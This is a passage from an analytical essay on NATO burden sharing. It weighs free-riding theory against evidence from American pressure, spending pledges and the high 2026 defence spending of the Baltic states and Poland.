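A fall in spending can also be misleading, since cooperation may save countries money. *Free riding, network effects, and burden sharing in defense cooperation networks* finds that countries with deeper two-way defence ties spend less, and its evidence points more to efficiency than to free-riding. For example, two air forces that share a training school can both cut their budgets without training fewer pilots. In a study of how countries respond to an ally's spending, such savings could look like free-riding.

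### Other alliances, and countries that joined NATO

In *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, Alley (2021) tested the theory on 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. The study compares changes in members' military spending with their shares of the alliance's combined GDP. If small members free-ride because they are small, their spending should grow less than large members' spending, but Alley found little evidence that it did. To explain this, the Statecraft Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Virginia where Alley worked, suggested that alliance security may be only partly a public good, or that members may bargain over what each contributes.

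Alley's test could miss free-riding that began long ago. If a small country has always left most of its defence to a large ally, its budget may be very low but still grow as fast as everyone else's. The average across 204 alliances may also hide exceptions. Few of those alliances had, like NATO, one dominant member whose nuclear weapons protected the rest. Some scholars find that countries free-ride more on democracies, which they consider more trustworthy, according to E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending*. If so, NATO's small members had more reason than most small allies to rely on their largest ally.

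Neither Alley nor Plümper and Neumayer found more free-riding among smaller allies when they looked for it, even though they used very different methods and samples. This makes the exploitation hypothesis less convincing than the broader claim that allies rely on one another to some extent.

Another approach is to look at what countries spend after joining an alliance. *NATO Membership and Defense Spending* (Kuokštytė, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) compared countries that joined NATO after 1990 with similar countries that stayed outside. Because governments might have changed their budgets before joining, the study also examined the effect of entering the Membership Action Plan, NATO's programme for preparing candidates. Neither step had a statistically significant effect on military spending as a share of GDP. The researchers also calculated how large an average cut would be consistent with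 their data, and ruled out a significant free-riding effect in the medium and longer term.

This is stronger evidence about membership than a simple comparison of allies and neutrals, but it doesn't contradict the small negative response that Kuokštytė and Kuokštis found two years earlier. New members may spend more to bring their forces up to NATO's standards and less because they feel safer, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. They may still make small cuts later when their allies spend more. Like the neutrals in 1998, the countries outside NATO may have been free-riding on it. Most countries that joined after 1990 were in central and eastern Europe, so their experience may not apply to Belgium or Portugal.

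A survey experiment can separate an ally's effect from that of the common threat by asking people who face the same threat to consider different allied forces. In April 2026 Kuokštis, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *NATO Ally Presence and Public Preferences for Defense Spending*, set out to do this with 3,200 people in Lithuania. Participants considered an American withdrawal, a larger German force, both or neither. The survey measured their support for national defence spending and their willingness to defend the country. If Lithuanians free-ride, the prospect of more German troops would make them less willing to pay for their own, whereas reciprocity would make them more willing. Either result would show what voters want, but a government that has to find the money may decide differently.

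## Did American pressure and spending pledges make allies pay more before 2022?

Since NATO's first years, American governments have pressed their allies to spend more on defence, usually by threatening to bring troops home but also by asking them to sign spending pledges. Olson and Zeckhauser would have expected little from either method. In their theory, a large ally hurts itself by carrying out such a threat, and pledges and reproaches don't change what a small ally gains by spending less.

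### From the Lisbon goals to the German payments

The Lisbon goals of 1952 set the number of divisions the allies should field but no penalty for falling short. After the allies fell behind, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, threatened in late 1953 "an agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if the Europeans did not do more for themselves, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*. The allies went on to miss even the reduced goal of 30 divisions. In November 1959 President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that the United States was bearing almost all the cost of the nuclear deterrent. But Lanoszka quotes him conceding at the same meeting that the United States could not start withdrawing forces without Europe's agreement, so the allies had little reason to fear a withdrawal.

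Pressure worked better in the 1960s, when the Americans aimed it at one country and asked for money. American troops in West Germany spent dollars there, and other governments could exchange those dollars for American gold. From 1961 the West German government agreed to offset this spending by buying American weapons. The agreements of 1961 and 1963 each covered two years and were worth over $1 billion, or roughly a tenth of what West Germany was spending on defence.

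*Promises under Pressure* (Blankenship, 2018), a study of American alliances based partly on government archives, shows that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and other officials bluntly told the Germans that troops would leave if the payments stopped. West Germany bordered the Soviet bloc, so it could not easily test whether the threat was real. France was further from the Soviet army, and President Kennedy admitted that there was "not much we can do about France".

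The payments are an imperfect measure of whether American pressure worked. West Germany got weapons for its money and might have bought some anyway, perhaps from other suppliers. Its defence budget and army also grew in these years, but it had begun rebuilding an army only in 1955 and would probably have kept expanding it without American threats.

Politics also limited the pressure. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard's government fell in 1966, partly because he had given in over the payments while the German economy was struggling. American officials began to fear that if West Germany expected the United States to abandon it, it would build nuclear weapons or come to terms with the Soviet Union. They stopped tying troop levels to the payments, and the 1967 agreement brought in less money than the one before.

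After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the United States asked West Germany to raise its defence spending by 15%. West Germany planned an increase of about 3%, mostly for pay and benefits. The invasion had made the Soviet Union more frightening, but it had also quietened calls in Congress to bring American troops home.

### Mansfield's proposals and Nixon's use of them

Those calls came mainly from Mike Mansfield, the Democratic Senate majority leader, who in 1966 first proposed cutting American forces in Europe. His early resolutions were not binding, but in 1971 he introduced an amendment that would have required the government to halve its troops there. The Senate rejected it, and another attempt failed in 1973.

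President Nixon opposed Mansfield, but he and his officials used the threat from Congress to press the allies. They said they wanted the troops to stay, but warned that Congress might remove them unless Europe paid more. This was more credible than a threat by Nixon to withdraw the troops himself, because the allies only had to believe that he might lose a vote, not that he would damage his own country's position.

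The Germans took the warning seriously. They had held a fairly hard line in October 1970, but became much more willing to pay in mid-1971, after Mansfield introduced his amendment. The payments rose from over $1.5 billion under the 1969 agreement to over $2 billion under the one for 1972–73, although the dollar was losing value. In 1973 Congress passed an amendment that tied troop levels to the payments again, and the next agreement covered the American costs in full.

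Other European allies gave less. Pressure from senators helped persuade them to launch a joint programme of military improvements worth an extra $1 billion over five years. That came to $200 million a year between them, less than Denmark alone had spent on defence in 1964.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought that talk of withdrawal could also make allies spend less, because an ally that built up its army would give the Americans an excuse to leave. Blankenship (2025), in *Achieving burden-sharing*, acknowledges this danger and argues that a threat to leave works only if it comes with a believable promise to stay once the ally has paid, and Nixon offered both.

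### The 3% pledge, the Nunn amendment and Gates's warning

In 1977 the allies agreed to aim to raise their defence budgets by about 3% a year after inflation. Few European members met this goal consistently. It was also an odd measure of effort, because a country whose economy grew by 3% a year could meet it without spending a larger share of its GDP on defence.

In June 1984 Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat and a supporter of NATO, proposed an amendment to withdraw up to 90,000 American troops over three years unless the allies met the 3% goal or made certain improvements, such as building up their stocks of ammunition. The Senate rejected it by 55 votes to 41. That December the allies agreed to spend much more on shared airfields and other installations, which addressed one of Nunn's complaints. The threat may have helped bring about that agreement, but most allies still missed the 3% goal.

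In June 2011, shortly before he retired as defence secretary, Robert Gates warned of "dwindling appetite and patience" in Congress for defending countries that would not pay for their own defence. He did not specify a number of troops or a deadline. Lanoszka points out that fewer allies met the 2% guideline in 2014 than in 2006, when they adopted it.

Gates gave his warning when much of Europe was in a debt crisis and European Union rules limited how much its members could borrow. In *Transatlantic Burden-Sharing*, the political scientist and American army officer Jordan Becker reports that as EU members wrote those limits into national law, they spent less on defence and moved what was left from equipment to personnel. A vague warning was unlikely to raise spending under those conditions, so its failure is weak evidence about what a serious threat would have done.

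### The Wales pledge and Trump's first term

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. Meeting in Wales that September, the allies' presidents and prime ministers made their first spending pledge, according to FPRI's *In Conversation with Amb. Doug Lute and Col. Jordan Becker* (2024). Allies below 2% of GDP promised to stop cutting defence spending and to "aim to move towards" 2% within a decade. They also set a goal of spending 20% of their defence budgets on equipment. The pledge had no penalty, and a government could miss the 2% target without breaking the pledge because it had only promised to aim for it.

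Donald Trump threatened that the United States might not defend its allies. Asked in 2016 what would happen if Russia attacked, he said he didn't know and asked whether the allies had paid. Blankenship (2020), in *Protection's Price*, cites this remark alongside Kennedy's complaint in 1963 that the Europeans were "living off the fat of the land". In May 2017 Trump left a passage endorsing Article 5 out of his speech at NATO's headquarters. In 2020 he ordered nearly 12,000 troops out of Germany, which he called delinquent, but his successor, Joe Biden, halted the plan the next year.

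Eight years of pledges and threats did more to raise allies' spending than to bring them up to the target of 2% of GDP. Three of the 27 members with armed forces met the target in 2014, and seven of 29 did in 2022, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). Over the same period, the European allies and Canada raised their spending by 33% after inflation. That is about 3.6% a year, faster than the 3% goal that most of them had missed in the 1970s and 1980s. A country that goes from 1.2% to 1.8% of GDP has made a large effort but still misses the target.

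The rise has several possible causes besides American pressure. Russia had become more dangerous, Europe's economies were recovering, and some of the increase came in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Spending by the European allies and Canada began growing in 2015, two years before Trump took office. His pressure could also provoke defiance. American Action Forum's *The Cost of Not Sharing NATO's Burden* reported that Germany was backing away from its spending plans, which many people took as Chancellor Merkel standing up to Trump.

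In *Pledge and Forget?*, Becker (2024) tries to isolate the effect of the Wales pledge by comparing Denmark and Norway, NATO members that had signed it, with Finland and Sweden, which were then outside the alliance and had not. All four had reason to fear Russia after 2014, so that shared fear would not explain a faster rise in spending in Denmark and Norway. Becker concludes that the pledge raised spending, especially on equipment, because NATO gives its members public and private ways to influence one another's military plans.

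The design is sensible, but it rests on four countries, and the two that had signed the pledge were also the two that Trump was threatening. Becker had predicted in an earlier article, *Clearing the Air on Transatlantic Burden-Sharing, Part III* (2017), that it would be hard to separate the pledge's effect from that of tough talk in Washington. Becker was working at the American mission to NATO when the allies agreed the pledge, so this verdict is not wholly detached.

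Allies may also have signed the pledge because they already meant to spend more. In *Setting Targets*, Poast, Becker and Haesebrouck explain the pledge with a theory developed for environmental treaties, in which a government weighs its vulnerability to a problem against the cost of acting. If governments signed and largely complied for that reason, some of the increase would have happened without the pledge.

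### Measuring threats and reproaches

Blankenship tested the effect of threats statistically, using military spending by American allies around the world since 1950. Researchers can't directly observe how likely an ally thinks the United States is to leave, so Blankenship looked at conditions that should make leaving more believable, such as a weak American economy or the years after a long foreign war, when Americans are tired of commitments abroad. The analysis also compares allies close to an adversary with more distant ones. The table gives the main estimates.

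| Condition | Allies' military spending during the Cold War | Does the result hold when later years are added? |
|---|---|---|
| American presidency after a long foreign war | Grows about 4 percentage points faster a year | In some versions |
| American economic growth 1 point lower | Grows about 1 point faster a year | Yes |
| Aftermath of a Soviet or Russian invasion of another country | Grows about 7 points more slowly a year | Yes |
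| Ally among those most exposed to the adversary | 92% higher than for the least exposed | In some versions |
| Ally in a location valuable to the United States | 24% lower | Weakly, in some versions |

Once the model allowed for these conditions, larger allies did not spend a larger share of GDP on defence, which also counts against the exploitation hypothesis.

The first two rows fit the idea that allies pay more when they fear abandonment. But the study does not record whether anyone made a threat in those years. The United States has also fought only a few long wars since 1950, so another event in the early 1970s, for example, could account for a good part of the "post-war" effect. The whole model explains less than 7% of the variation in how fast allies' budgets grew.

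Blankenship explains the fourth row by arguing that American threats to leave frighten exposed allies more, so they spend more, but the joint product model predicts the same difference without any threats. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023), in *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia*, also found that allies with exposed borders had higher defence burdens from 2009 to 2019, while the size of an ally's economy did not predict its burden. They accept both explanations, counting a vulnerable border and the fear of losing American protection as private reasons to pay.

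The fall in spending after invasions is the most surprising result, since frightened countries would be expected to arm. Blankenship takes it as a sign that allies respond more to the risk of abandonment than to the threat from the enemy. Free-riding would also explain it, because an invasion tends to make the United States more committed to its allies, as in 1968, and they can then leave more of their defence to the Americans.

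Olson and Zeckhauser's explanation is partly compatible with one based on the threat of abandonment, although Blankenship presents the two as rivals. If an ally raises its budget when it begins to doubt American protection, then that protection had been keeping its budget down, which is free-riding in the ordinary sense. The evidence on threats therefore supports the claim that allies rely on one another, but it counts against the claims that small allies free-ride most and that a large ally can do nothing about free-riding.

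Public criticism without a threat does not seem to raise allied spending. In *Transatlantic Shakedown*, Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024) collected American presidents' statements about allied spending and analysed the language partly with machine learning. They compared it with changes in NATO members' budgets, both overall and in each of the four types of spending that NATO tracks, and considered other influences such as outside threats, economic growth and unemployment. They concluded that negative language was at best ineffective and might reduce allies' contributions in the long run.

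Presidents may scold allies because the allies' defence budgets are falling, which would make scolding look harmful even if it had no effect. The weaker conclusion, that shaming does not raise spending, is therefore safer than the conclusion that it lowers spending. It also agrees with research summarised in *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma in U.S. Alliances* (Blankenship 2024), in which threats of abandonment raised allies' contributions but criticism alone did not.

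### Did the United States get something in return?

So far we have treated low European budgets as a failure of American policy. Another view is that they were partly what the United States was spending money to achieve.

Lanoszka offers two explanations for low spending that do not involve free-riding. The first, which Fettweis also gives, is that Western Europe faced no urgent military threat between the Soviet collapse and 2014. The second is a bargain over nuclear weapons. NATO already relied on American nuclear weapons to offset the stronger Soviet army, and in the late 1950s West Germany, France and Italy began a joint project to produce their own. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project soon after he returned to power in France, which went on to build its own bomb.

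The American government did not want its other allies to build nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy promised to keep six divisions in West Germany to get it to sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests. He and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, also threatened to withdraw protection if the Germans built a bomb. West Germany thus received American troops in exchange for giving up what Lanoszka considers the only truly effective deterrent for a weaker state, a concession that did not appear in its defence budget.

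Some scholars extend the bargain beyond nuclear weapons. *Hierarchy of Membership and Burden Sharing in a Military Alliance* (Weber, Weber and Wiesmeth, 2019) describes NATO as a trade in which the United States provides security and its allies give up some freedom to set their own strategy. Blankenship calls the American side of this trade the burden-sharing dilemma. By paying for its allies' defence, the United States gains influence over matters ranging from trade to nuclear weapons, but allies that can defend themselves can more easily ignore its wishes. Blankenship notes that this is why American officials have worried about European plans for joint defence outside NATO, even while asking Europe to do more.

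The bargaining view is a useful correction to the idea that the United States got nothing for its money, but an ally could make a real contribution and still free-ride. West Germany, for example, could have given up nuclear weapons as its part of a bargain and then bought fewer tanks because American tanks were already there.

The nuclear bargain also explains some allies' spending much better than others'. West Germany and Italy could plausibly have built a bomb, but Luxembourg, which had the lowest burden in the alliance in 1964, could not. Britain kept its nuclear weapons and France acquired some, so neither had given them up in return for protection. Sweden had no alliance with the United States, yet Becker's 2017 article found that Swedish military spending tended to move in the opposite direction to American spending, at least as strongly as Norway's did. Free-riding can explain that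 more easily than a bargain over protection can.

If the United States had agreed to low allied budgets in return for influence, it is also odd that American presidents from Eisenhower to Trump complained about them. A defender of the bargaining view could answer that complaining is part of bargaining, and that the United States wanted both the influence and the money. That is believable, but it makes the view hard to test. Nobody wrote down the terms, so an analyst can treat almost any shortfall as one the Americans had accepted.

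### Were Olson and Zeckhauser right about threats and moral appeals?

Their doubts about threats fit the small allies better than West Germany. In their model, West Germany's economy was far too small for a threat of complete abandonment to make sense. The United States avoided this problem by threatening to withdraw only some of its troops, and its threats worked for about five years in the 1960s and again in the early 1970s.

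A threat to leave an ally can work without being very believable if the loss would be great enough. Suppose a government sees a 5% chance that its ally will leave, and being left alone would be as bad as losing 40% of national income. It should be willing to pay up to 2% of national income to remove the risk. Blankenship ranks the damage abandonment would do above the credibility of the threat, because even a small chance of it worries a country with a far stronger enemy just across its border. A public promise to leave can make the danger more believable. Jimmy Carter promised in his 1976 campaign to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. Officials and Congress defeated the plan, but the South Koreans had been worried enough to raise their defence spending substantially.

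By this logic, a large ally has little leverage over a country that feels safe. This may explain why the Americans could do so little about France, and why Gates's warning failed at a time when few Europeans expected an invasion.

Olson and Zeckhauser's view of moral appeals has held up well. Kennedy's complaint implied that Europeans were putting their own comfort before their defence. Becker tested a version of this charge in a 2017 article and found that between 1995 and 2014, European countries that spent a larger share of GDP on health also spent slightly more on defence. Health spending accounted for only about 4% of the differences in defence spending, but there was no sign that it was crowding out defence. Presidents who blamed their allies' character probably misjudged why those allies spent so little, and the evidence on shaming suggests that the blame did not change how much they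 spent.

The Wales pledge is harder to reconcile with their view. It had no penalty for falling short, and in their theory a government has no reason to keep a promise that costs more than it brings. If Becker is right that the pledge raised spending, some governments cared about missing a target they had agreed to in front of their allies. A published target may raise spending when speeches don't, because defence ministers can cite it in budget arguments at home. The threat from Russia gave them another argument in the same years, and nobody has yet shown how much the pledge and the threat each contributed.

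## Why do small allies near Russia now spend the largest shares?

In 2014, when the allies promised in Wales to aim to spend 2% of GDP on defence, Lithuania was spending 0.88%. NATO expects it to spend 5.33% in 2026, the largest share in the alliance. Estonia, Latvia and Poland come next, and all four countries border Russia. The three Baltic states are also among NATO's smallest economies, so the exploitation hypothesis predicts that they would spend some of the smallest shares.

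### What the allies are spending in 2026

The table gives defence burdens for ten allies. The 2014 and 2021 figures come from NATO (2025). The 2026 figures are NATO's estimates from July 2026, as reported by ICDS and by Lrytas' *NATO skelbia narių išlaidas gynybai pagal BVP* (2026).

| Ally | 2014 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 0.88% | 1.95% | 5.33% |
| Estonia | 1.90% | 2.02% | 5.11% |
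| Latvia | 0.97% | 2.16% | 4.92% |
| Poland | 1.86% | 2.19% | 4.68% |
| Greece | 2.24% | 3.66% | 3.65% |
| United States | 3.71% | 3.48% | 3.17% |
| Germany | 1.16% | 1.43% | 2.69% |
| United Kingdom | 2.14% | 2.29% | 2.56% |
| France | 1.82% | 1.90% | 2.2% |
| Slovenia | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.61% |

Denmark, Norway and Sweden will also spend more than 3%, while ten allies will spend only slightly more than 2%. NATO expects only Slovenia to fall short of 2%, though ICDS thinks Czechia might too.

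Estimates for a year still in progress are based on governments' plans, which can be too optimistic. In March 2026, NATO's *The Secretary General’s Annual Report 2025* (2026) stated that every ally had reached 2% in 2025. NATO then asked Czechia, Slovenia and Albania to resubmit some of their data, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026). The July figures, which use actual spending, put Czechia at 1.86% for 2025, Slovenia at 1.57% and Albania at 1.48%.

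In current dollars, News.at's *Fünf NATO-Mitgliedstaaten erreichen 2026 Fünf-Prozent-Ziel* (2026) puts 2026 spending by the European allies and Canada at $777 billion, and TRT Haber's *NATO ülkelerinin savunma harcamaları 1,8 trilyon doları aşacak* puts the NATO total at about $1.81 trillion. In constant 2021 dollars, which remove the effects of inflation and exchange rates, ICDS puts the European allies and Canada at about $634 billion and the United States at $850 billion. All the growth rates below use constant dollars because they are the right measure of growth.

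The European and Canadian share of NATO's total spending rose from 30.3% in 2021 to 42.7% in 2026, while American spending rose by only about 3%. The United States still pays more than its proportional share, with about 57% of the spending and about 52% of the members' combined GDP, but the margin is smaller than in 1964, when it paid 71% and had 60% of the income.

The Baltic states spend a large share of their GDP on defence, but the sums are small. NATO estimates that the three countries together spent about $5.6 billion in 2025, or 0.4% of the alliance's total. Germany's budget grew by over $40 billion between 2022 and 2025, according to CSIS, about seven times the three Baltic budgets combined. Germany's rearmament therefore matters far more than Lithuania's to the funding of NATO's defence. The Baltic figures are more useful as evidence of what makes a small country spend heavily.

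### The Hague pledge and the Ankara summit

At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's leaders replaced the 2% target agreed in Wales with a commitment to spend 5% of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP must go on core defence, under NATO's usual definition of military spending. Up to 1.5% can go on related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies and supporting the arms industry. The allies also agreed to submit annual plans for reaching 3.5%, which the old target had not required. They will review the commitment in 2029, after Donald Trump's term ends.

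The 1.5% target is much easier to meet. NATO expects 17 allies to reach it in 2026, but only five to reach the 3.5% target for core defence. Many governments were probably already paying for roads, ports and network security that they can now count towards the 1.5%. NATO's published spending shares exclude this spending, so Lithuania's 5.33% is core defence alone.

Spain obtained an exemption from the target and has ruled out going above 2.1%, a refusal it repeated in 2026. The largest western European economies are also still far from the target. The National reports that France is aiming for about 2.5% by the end of the decade and Italy for 2.8% in 2027, while Germany has exempted defence from its constitutional borrowing limit and plans a defence budget of more than €200 billion by 2030.

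The allies met again in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, where they were supposed to present credible spending plans. They also announced joint purchases of tanker aircraft, surveillance drones and radar planes. Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026) reports that they met amid quarrels over American ambitions to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory, and over allies' help to the United States against Iran.

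A month earlier, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had criticised allies that lacked a credible path to the new target. He announced a six-month review of American forces and bases in Europe, and said that the United States would make its "annual NATO dues" depend on other members' spending. CSIS suggests that he may have meant the American contribution to common funding, which was less than €700 million in 2025, or about 0.05% of all members' military spending. Withholding it would cost the allies little, so the review of American forces is a more serious threat.

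### Does size still matter?

We can repeat Olson and Zeckhauser's test by ranking the 31 allies with armed forces by GDP and by defence burden. NATO's full table of estimates for 2025 has no figure for Germany, so we use the 2.39% that DW reported in March 2026. We also use the July revisions for Czechia, Slovenia and Albania.

| Countries compared | Number | Year | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
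| Olson and Zeckhauser's members | 14 | 1964 | 0.49 |
| The same fourteen | 14 | 2025 | 0.17 |
| All allies with armed forces | 31 | 2025 | 0.16 |
| Without the six that border Russia | 25 | 2025 | 0.46 |
| Also without Denmark and Sweden | 23 | 2025 | 0.50 |

Across the whole alliance, the correlation of 0.16 is far from statistically significant. The figure for the original fourteen members is almost the same, so NATO's enlargement does not explain why the correlation is so much lower than in 1964. Most of those fourteen have cut their burdens sharply since then. The American burden fell from 9.0% in 1964 to 3.2% in 2025, while Denmark's barely changed, from 3.3% to 3.2%. As a result, Denmark rose from thirteenth place among the fourteen to joint second.

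The correlation is much higher among allies that feel safer. Leaving out the six members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Poland) raises it to 0.46, which is significant at the 5% level even in the stricter two-sided test. Also leaving out Denmark and Sweden, which are close to Russia but don't border it, makes little difference.

Most of this improvement comes from the three Baltic states. They account for about 40% of the sum of squared differences between the two rankings, and leaving out only those three would raise the correlation from 0.16 to 0.41. Portugal had a similar effect in 1964, when it was a small ally with its own urgent reason to pay for an army.

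Excluding the countries that border Russia removes the five highest burdens of 2025, and dropping the countries that fit worst will improve almost any correlation. But geography determines which countries border Russia, so an analyst can't choose them to suit the result. The group also includes Finland, whose burden of 2.77% was not especially high.

The figure of 0.46 is sensitive to the choice of countries and estimates. Without the United States it falls to 0.40, just short of significance by the stricter test. With NATO's original estimates for Czechia, Slovenia and Albania it would have been 0.37, because the revisions moved these three smaller economies to the bottom of the ranking. Thirteen allies were between 2.00% and 2.06%, so close that their order means little. Treating them as tied gives 0.51, so the general tendency doesn't depend on those differences.

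For the same 25 countries, the correlation in 2014 was only about 0.21 (Sweden, Montenegro and North Macedonia had not yet joined NATO). Since then, Germany and the Netherlands have risen in the ranking, while Albania, Croatia and Montenegro have fallen. Rearmament has therefore made the pattern among countries away from Russia's border look more like the one Olson and Zeckhauser described. Italy, Canada and Spain remain large exceptions because they have big economies but spent about 2%.

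### Russia's invasion

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the most obvious cause of the rise. In the eight years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO's total spending grew by only 12%, partly because American spending was nearly flat. It then grew by 23% from 2022 to 2025. Spending by the European allies and Canada grew by 33% in the first period and 54% in the second.

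The 54% figure slightly overstates the change because the later total includes the budgets of Finland, which joined NATO in 2023, and Sweden, which joined in 2024, but the earlier total doesn't. Counting both countries in both totals gives about 48%, or 14% a year, which is still about four times the yearly rate between 2014 and 2022. The next table makes the same correction for each year.

| Year | Growth in European and Canadian spending | Events |
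|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.8% | Russia invades Ukraine |
| 2023 | 7.8% | Finland joins NATO |
| 2024 | 15.5% | Sweden joins; Trump campaigns for the presidency |
| 2025 | Nearly 20% | Trump takes office; the Hague pledge |
| 2026 | 11% (estimate) | The Ankara summit |

The location of the largest increases also suggests that concern about Russia is driving spending. In 2023 spending rose by 51% in Denmark, 48% in Poland, 36% in Estonia and 34% in Latvia, compared with about 5% in France and a fall of about 1% in Italy. SpaceWar attributes Lithuania's record budget for 2026 to the worsening security of NATO's eastern members since the invasion. Finland and Sweden gave up generations of military non-alignment to join the alliance (Euronews, 2026), which suggests that the alarm was real.

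Being close to the war did not affect every ally's spending in the same way. Hungary, Slovakia and Romania all border Ukraine, yet NATO estimated that they spent 2.06%, 2.04% and 2.28% of GDP on defence in 2025. Finland has a much longer border with Russia than any other ally but spent a smaller share than Denmark, which does not border Russia. Finland's use of conscripts, whose full cost does not appear in its budget, may explain part of that gap.

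Greece does not fit the pattern of high spending by allies near Russia. Its spending fell by 27% in 2023, the first full year of the war, and CSIS found that it was the only ally whose spending did not outpace inflation between 2022 and 2025. Greece has long armed mainly against Turkey, so its fifth place in 2026 is little evidence that the Russian threat raises spending.

The invasion also does not easily explain why some allies waited so long to raise spending sharply. Belgium's defence spending grew by about 3% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, then by 57% in 2025. Governments need time to pass budgets and order weapons, but Poland increased its spending sharply within a year.

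### Doubt about American protection

Allies may also be paying more because they no longer trust the United States to defend them. The American government now says Europe should take primary responsibility for its conventional defence, according to Al-Monitor (2026). In March 2026 Trump complained that NATO countries had done "absolutely nothing" to help with Iran and wrote that the United States needed nothing from NATO.

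In the theory, this kind of doubt works like a cut in American forces, even if the American military budget has not shrunk. American spending has not fallen since 2021, so the allies cannot have been replacing American forces lost to budget cuts.

Doubt about American protection fits the timing of only the later increases. European and Canadian spending grew by more than 15% in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Allies might have been preparing for his return, especially after his remark about "delinquent" allies that February, but most governments had probably planned their 2024 budgets by then. Poland and Denmark made their big increases even earlier, in 2023.

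Lithuania's budget also suggests that its government has not given up on the Americans. The Ministry of National Defense lists a national army division and air defence among its priorities for 2026, but it is also setting aside more money to host American, German and other allied troops. The government would have little reason to pay to host the Americans if it expected them to leave whatever it did, but good reason if, like West Germany in the 1960s, it feared they might leave.

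Denmark may be the ally with the most reason to doubt American protection, because the American president wants part of its territory. Its defence spending rose by 45% in 2025, but Norway's rose by 50% without any such dispute. Norway has become the first European ally on record to spend more per head than the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025).

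Losing American protection would affect all the allies, including those far from Russia, because they rely on the same nuclear deterrent. Yet Spain refuses to spend more than 2.1% of GDP, and Portugal spent exactly 2.00% in 2025. Spain and Portugal plausibly have less to fear if the Americans leave, but then doubt about American protection matters mainly where governments already fear Russia, and the two causes predict almost the same pattern of spending. Measuring how much each government's trust in the United States has fallen since 2021 would help to separate them, but nobody has done so.

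### American pressure

The best evidence for pressure from other allies is that so many countries stopped almost exactly at the 2% target. In NATO's original estimates for 2025, 16 of the 31 allies with armed forces spent between 2.00% and 2.06% of GDP on defence. Fear of Russia is unlikely to have led Belgium, Canada, Italy, Luxembourg and Spain to choose almost the same share in the same year. The similarity is easier to explain if those governments were spending mainly to satisfy the Americans and their other allies, who expected them to meet the target.

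The effect is clearer when we compare two groups of countries. The first is the eight frontline allies, meaning the six that border Russia plus Denmark and Sweden. The second is Belgium, Canada, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal and Spain, which all spent less than 1.6% of GDP in 2024. Slovenia did too, but we leave it out because NATO later cut its 2025 figures sharply.

| Group | Growth in spending, 2022–24 | Growth in spending, 2024–25 | Extra spending in 2025 |
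|---|---|---|---|
| Eight frontline allies | 63% | 27% | $21 billion |
| Six allies below 1.6% in 2024 | 17% | 40% | $41 billion |

The frontline allies raised their spending fastest in the first two years after the invasion. The other six waited until Trump was back in office and the allies were negotiating the Hague pledge, then added about twice as much money in a single year. NATO put the total 2025 increase for the European allies and Canada at just over $90 billion, so these six supplied a large part of it.

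This comparison has two weaknesses. Countries with low burdens in 2024 were bound to have had slow budget growth until then, although nothing guaranteed that they would catch up a year later. The Wales pledge also set 2024 as the date by which allies should be moving to 2%, so some governments may have been keeping an old promise late rather than responding to Trump.

Pressure can raise reported spending more easily than it raises military strength. Czechia, Slovenia and Albania had each reported spending between 2.00% and 2.02% of GDP on defence for 2025, before the revisions put them below the 2% target. These may have been honest forecasting errors, but it is at least suspicious that all three forecasts were just above the target.

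American pressure is a poor explanation for the largest shares. Poland spent 3.27% of GDP in 2023, when the target was 2%, and the Baltic states are now well above the new 3.5% target, nine years before the deadline. Similar complaints from Trump also achieved much less in his first term, when European and Canadian spending grew by between 4% and 6% a year from 2017 to 2020.

Some of the difference between allies may reflect what they can afford. The National reports that Germany and many Nordic and eastern members have found room in their budgets, while Britain, France, Italy and Spain are struggling, which helps explain why France spends a smaller share than Germany. But what a government can afford depends partly on what it is willing to give up, and a frightened government may cut pensions or raise taxes rather than cut military spending.

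Russia's invasion is therefore the most likely main cause of the frontline allies' high defence spending, while American pressure is the most likely main cause of the late rush to 2% among allies further west. Doubt about American protection probably contributed to both, since a threat to leave works only on an ally that thinks the Americans might do it.

### Do the Baltic burdens refute the theory?

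The Baltic states contradict the exploitation hypothesis if "larger" means having a bigger GDP. Most statistical tests have used that definition, and under it the hypothesis fails for the alliance as a whole in 2025. But Olson and Zeckhauser measured an ally's size by how much it values the alliance's defence, and Lithuania may count as large by that standard because it fears Russia.

Olson and Zeckhauser's simplest model can't explain Lithuania's high defence spending, however frightened its people are, because it predicts that such a small ally would spend nothing. To explain that spending, a model must include some benefit to Lithuania that its allies don't share, as the joint product model does.

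That model can explain the increase in at least two ways. For an ally too small to affect NATO's total, the burden depends on the weight it puts on defence and on the share of defence's value that is private. Lithuania's burden rose from 1.95% in 2021 to 5.33% in 2026. If half of the value is private, the model implies that the weight rose from about 0.04 to 0.10, as it would if Lithuania had become more frightened of Russia. If the weight instead stayed at 0.06, the model implies that the private share grew from about 31% to 88%, as it would if Lithuania had come to depend on troops on its own soil, perhaps because it trusts its allies less.

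Both accounts are believable and fit the figures exactly, so we can't tell from Lithuania's budget which is right. The theory is easier to test if we judge who is in danger without looking at military spending. A border with Russia is a fairly good measure of danger, and the correlation of 0.46 among the remaining allies modestly supports the idea that size matters once danger is roughly similar. Hungary and Slovakia are evidence against that idea, unless their governments see less danger than their location suggests.

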